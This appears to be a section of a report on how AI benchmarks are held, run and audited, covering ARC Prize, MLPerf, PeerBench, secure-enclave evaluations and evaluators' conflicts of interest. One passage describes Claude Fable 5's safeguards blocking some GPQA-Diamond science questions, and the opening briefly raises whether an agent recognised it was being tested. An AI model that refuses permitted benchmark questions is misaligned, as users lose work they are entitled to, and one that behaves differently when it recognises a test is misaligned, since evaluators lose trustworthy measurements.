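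Few outsiders will repeat a test that costs tens of thousands of dollars a run, even while the model is available. Stored logs therefore matter more, but they may lack the model's private reasoning. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1's reasoning for ten business days before the model's release, but its assessment still relied mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. An outsider without such access can check what an agent did and whether it passed, but may be unable to tell why it chose a particular action or whether it recognised the task.

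Publishing tasks or complete logs makes a score easier to check, but it also lets the tasks leak into training data. Even new tasks can be based on material the model was trained on. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on mathematics problems drawn from papers posted in June 2026, the last month its training data covers, and could not rule out that the data included some of the papers. Keeping tasks private makes a score harder to check. For a benchmark of 71 physics problems, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements and reported scores on this internal version, so outsiders cannot rerun the same test unless Anthropic shares the corrections.

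Epoch AI divides the original FrontierMath into 12 public problems and 338 others, and takes its main scores from the 338. It recommends that readers study the logs for the public problems to see how the harness works. Outsiders can therefore inspect the method in detail, but they have to rely on Epoch AI's marking for the main scores.

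## Who should hold the tests and run them

Epoch AI's mix of public and private problems in FrontierMath is a compromise. Anyone can check an open test, but its questions can end up in training data. Truong and colleagues cite an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. A closed test is less likely to leak this way, but readers have to trust its holders, who may have a faulty answer key or rank one of their own clients.

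### Private questions and a public method

Truong and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, propose keeping a benchmark's content private: the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the formula that turns marks into a score. They would publish its design, meaning the ability the test is meant to measure and evidence that the scores reflect it.

Their main precedent is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps the questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI tests need stricter secrecy because a student remembers only a few questions, while a vendor's servers receive every question in full and can store it.

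The paper compares the SAT with four tests of AI systems:

| Test | Questions | Published method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test | Secret, often even after the test | Protocols, metrics and error analyses | Little detail about particular tasks |
| SEAL, from the data company Scale AI | Secret | Broad task categories | Scale AI also supplies training data |
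| Chatbot Arena | New ones from users | Ranking rules and code | Vendors can tune models to a known formula |
| HELM, from Stanford | Public | Nearly everything, including models' answers | Models may have trained on the questions |

If Scale AI uses similar kinds of task in its training data and its SEAL tests, its clients' models will be better prepared than others, even if no one leaks a question.

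Economic theory gives another reason for secrecy. Truong and colleagues cite a model by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer in which the agent knows a test's possible weightings but not which one will apply. Suppose a benchmark covers coding and writing, and a vendor has ten units of effort, each of which adds one point in one subject. If the vendor knows that coding counts for 80%, it does best by putting all its effort into coding, which scores 8. If the weights are equally likely to be 80/20 or 20/80, the same choice scores either 8 or 2, while an even split always scores 5. Both choices average 5, so a risk-averse vendor will work on both subjects.

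The proposal is less clear about marking. Truong and colleagues count the matching rule as private content, but elsewhere list scoring criteria among the things to publish. Secret marking rules would have hidden faults like those in τ-bench and ComtradeBench. In most cases, the holder could publish the whole harness, including the grader, and withhold only the questions and answers.

Vendors can also prepare for a published format without seeing the private tasks. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that it may have trained the model on similar puzzles. There is no evidence that Anthropic had the actual games. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with the older Claude Fable 5. Its record on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the format.

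### ARC Prize's testing policy

The ARC Prize Foundation already follows much of this approach. It publishes its harness code and, for each model, a configuration file with the reasoning level, the token limit and any tools. Anyone can run the same software on the public games. It also publishes replays of models' runs, so readers can follow a game action by action.

Because the semi-private games have to pass through vendors' servers, ARC Prize requires every vendor to agree not to store the prompts or replies (zero data retention). It keeps web search off because a search could reveal a private task, and it plans a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

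Other rules protect the foundation's independence. It names its donors and promises that they will have no say in what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. Staff and board members must disclose any interest in a vendor and withdraw from decisions about that vendor's models. A panel of three academics reviews the policy, but not each result.

ARC Prize must publish the score of a model tested before release within 30 days of the release. If the model is already public, the deadline is 30 days after the test ends. Sponsors cannot extend the deadline, which gives ARC Prize more freedom than OpenAI's assessors have. A vendor can still hide a bad result by never releasing the model.

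The foundation checks outsiders' harnesses by comparing their scores on the public and semi-private games. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a new score only if the two scores differ by at most 15 points. Schema, the harness that scored 95.35% on the public games, would need at least 80.35% on the semi-private ones.

### Where the policy falls short

ARC Prize has to rely on vendors' promises about data. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required all users to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Its refusal protected the test games but left readers without an independent score. ARC Prize later published a score for Fable 5.2. If it kept to its rule, Anthropic must have accepted different terms.

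ARC Prize looks for leaks by tracking the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a warning. That works if models normally do better on the public tasks. But for ARC-AGI-3, it now expects higher scores on the semi-private games, so a leak of those games would widen the gap. The best models also score near 100%, which leaves little room for a gap.

ARC Prize's results are also inconsistent with its spending limit. It states that no semi-private run can cost more than $10,000 and notes on its leaderboard that only systems below that amount appear. But by its own figures, all twelve of GPT-6 Astra's runs exceeded the limit, and together they cost about $358,500. Claude Opus 4.8 had already exceeded it in June, after which ARC Prize promised a hard cap for each game.

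Applying the limit to only some models could distort the ranking, because the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332. If every game cost the same, it would have reached $10,000 with about 58% of the games finished. A rival that had to stop at that point could score at most about 58%, even if it played perfectly.

ARC Prize promises that sponsors get no special influence over its benchmarks, but its *Contribute to Open AI Progress* page offers selected donors places in advisory groups that help set the criteria for new benchmarks, and offers significant contributors possible seats on the board. Another version of the page lists Google's $100,000 as the largest disclosed donation. That would cover less than a third of the cost of the Astra tests at list prices, so free API credits from a vendor may be worth more to the foundation than cash donations.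 ARC Prize accepts such credits only if they are unrestricted, and it discloses them.

François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who sit on the board, also run Ndea, an AI company. The recusal rule would exclude them from decisions about Ndea's models, but it does not clearly cover decisions about competitors' models, and they could have an interest in those decisions too.

ARC Prize's academic panel does less than the foundation first suggested. The foundation announced the panel alongside sponsorship from five AI companies, and its four members were to "audit and validate" the testing method. The panel now has three members and provides a high-level review.

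### Common rules, equal access and a shared auditor

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own machines under common rules. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entrants in the "closed" division must use the same model as the reference version, while those in the "open" division may change it.

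An auditor can then inspect the machine. MLCommons' *MLPerf Audit Guidelines* require the auditor to compare the machine's hardware and software with what the company submitted, and to have the company reproduce the result with the same code. The company must explain any discrepancy in writing. But MLPerf keeps its review committee's deliberations confidential to members and that round's entrants, so customers see less of the process than competitors do.

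MLCommons also controls how companies advertise their results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow a company to compare an MLPerf result only with a compatible one, and require the company to identify any difference in version, division or verification status. A similar rule for AI launches would have required OpenAI to label the different setups in its Terminal-Bench 4.0 row.

MLPerf's rules would transfer to language models more easily than its open tasks would, because knowing the questions in advance can make a model look more capable, though it does not make a chip faster. Anyone auditing a model's mathematics score would also have to check what the vendor trained on and how many versions it tried.

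Epoch AI uses a different arrangement for a set of unsolved mathematical problems, 14 in its first version. No answer key exists, so a program called a verifier checks whether a proposed solution has the required properties. Epoch AI offers access to the verifiers for a fee, on uniform terms and never exclusively, according to its *FrontierMath* announcement of the set. This avoids the unequal access that OpenAI's ownership created in the original benchmark.

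Buyers must tell Epoch AI and the problem's author about any success. The announcement mentions no requirement to report failures, so readers might learn that a model solved a problem without learning how many times it had failed first. The fee may also keep out small research groups, though they can still try the problems.

A nonprofit auditor could run the tests that vendors now report for themselves. It would receive each model shortly before release, run it in a standard harness and in the vendor's preferred one, and publish both scores. Euro NCAP has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part because a good rating helps sales. Vendors, governments and foundations could share the auditor's costs, but no vendor would sit on its board.

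Such an auditor would still need a secure income. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Foundation money reduces an evaluator's dependence on vendors but can make it dependent on one donor.

The auditor would also have to decide how to score questions that a model's safeguards block. Vals AI, an independent testing company, published two results for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA-Diamond. The model scored 93.18%, ranking second, when the older Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 55.56%, ranking 94th, when those questions counted as failures. Even an auditor with no commercial interest would have to choose one method or publish both results.

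### Tests that expire

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, a system in which each test counts for only one round, which lasts about a month. Many independent validators write private questions and scoring programs. Before testing any models, each validator publishes a hash of this material, a short code calculated from its contents. The hash does not reveal the questions, but any later change to them would be detectable because the hash would no longer match.

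The validators then question the models and publish hashes of the answers. A public source of random numbers selects some questions to reveal, and other validators check them against the hashes and repeat the tests. At the end of the round, everyone publishes everything and retires the questions.

The random selection makes fraud risky. If a validator has falsified a share *q* of the results and the system reveals *r* of them, the chance of revealing at least one false result is about

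1 − (1 − q)^r.

If 5% of the results are falsified and 40 are revealed, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the revealed results is false. Other validators would still have to recognise it as false, which can be difficult when a model gives different answers on different runs.

Vendors can see PeerBench's questions during the test. To limit the damage, PeerBench scores only models that came out before the validators wrote the questions. This requires a constant supply of new questions, and Wohnig and colleagues leave how to combine scores from different tests fairly to future work. A month may also be too short to find errors in difficult questions. FrontierMath's faulty answers remained for much longer, even though specialists wrote the questions.

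### Hiding the questions and the model from each other

Evaluators of a closed model usually have to send their questions to its vendor. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. Giving the evaluator the model's weights instead puts the vendor's property at risk.

A secure enclave can protect both. It is an isolated part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. In a procedure called remote attestation, a chip measures the software loaded into the enclave and signs the measurement with a key that nobody can extract. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype for running benchmark tests on Amazon's version of this technology.

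*Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how two organisations can run a test in an enclave using PySyft, an open-source program. The vendor prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares the questions and the evaluation code. One of them starts the enclave. Both then request a signed hash to confirm what software it contains, upload their material, and review and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test. The host's only special power is to switch the enclave off.

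PySyft's developer, the nonprofit OpenMined, rehearsed an early version with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Most of that time was spent agreeing what to run, while transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

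A trial with secret weights and prompts followed in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash-Lite model in enclaves on Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The research group AVERI tested the model with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

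The trial shows that a vendor and an outside evaluator can both keep real secrets during a test. But Google used a small model from an older generation, so it risked less than it would have with its best model. Google also owned the cloud that hosted the test. Trask and colleagues argue that users need not trust the cloud company, because they can check the chip's signature, but they do need to trust whoever runs the checking service. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves, and *Attestable Audits* lists several of them.

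Enclaves can make a faulty test harder to correct. OpenAI noticed wrong answers in FrontierMath's key, but a vendor that sees neither the questions nor the responses could not do the same. Enclaves are also harder to use for agent tests, because an agent that browses the web sends information out of the enclave. The rehearsal covered only simple questions to a model.

### Who owns the testers

Keeping test questions secret from vendors helps less if a vendor owns part of the company that writes the questions. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. Scale AI said it remained independent, but any SEAL ranking that includes Meta's models now comes from a company that Meta partly owns. Scale AI already had a conflict of interest because it sells training data.

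In 2026 OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes software that developers use to test their own AI applications, including products built on rival models. OpenAI said it would keep developing the open-source version. Users can check in the open code how Promptfoo marks an answer, but OpenAI can still decide which models and tests receive the most attention.

No vendor owns Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, but Arena sells evaluation services to vendors. It has also raised money from venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies that Arena ranks. Arena's published code and rules are a partial safeguard against these conflicts of interest.

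None of these relationships proves that anyone has altered a score. Disclosure lets readers allow for that possibility, and a recusal rule like ARC Prize's removes some of the opportunities to do it. Neither helps much when the whole company has an interest in the result, since nobody there without a stake can replace the people who withdraw.

### What the law requires

Two recent American state laws address AI safety but set no rules for the coding and mathematics scores in launch announcements. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

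Illinois goes further with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. If a developer's safety case depends on a test of dangerous abilities, an auditor may have to examine that test, and the choice of harness would then matter. A score used only to advertise a product would probably fall outside the audit.

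The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it, which may limit the auditor's independence.

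### Choosing an arrangement

The ratings below are judgements, and each assumes that the people involved follow their own rules.

| Arrangement | Independence | Resistance to leaks | Reproducibility | Elicitation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open benchmark (HELM) | High | Low | High | Depends on the tester | Low |
| Vendor's test with an audit (MLPerf) | Medium | Low with public tasks | High | High for the vendor's own model | Medium |
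| Company's closed test (SEAL) | Depends on its owners | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Nonprofit's semi-private test (ARC Prize) | Fairly high | Medium | High for the method, low for the score | High with two harnesses | High |
| Single-use tests (PeerBench) | High if validators are independent | High | High after publication | Medium | High and recurring |
| Secure enclave | Depends on who writes the test | High | Medium | Low for agents so far | Medium to high |

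For comparisons between vendors, a nonprofit with an open harness and private tasks is the best of these options. It can run every model in the same setup and also report how each does with its own vendor's features. ARC Prize would be a stronger example if it applied its spending limit equally and kept donors out of decisions about new benchmarks. It could also follow PeerBench and publish its semi-private games after retiring them, so that outsiders could check the old scores.

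Vendors should continue to run their own tests of how much a model can do, because they know best how to elicit its abilities. An audit could establish whether they used the stated model and settings and how many attempts they did not report. Assessors embedded with a vendor can examine more than a score, but the vendor sets the terms.

Enclaves (sealed computers) are most useful when a leaked question would itself be dangerous, as in some tests of hacking or biological knowledge. For an ordinary benchmark, replacing the questions every year may be easier than persuading each vendor to load its best model into an enclave.
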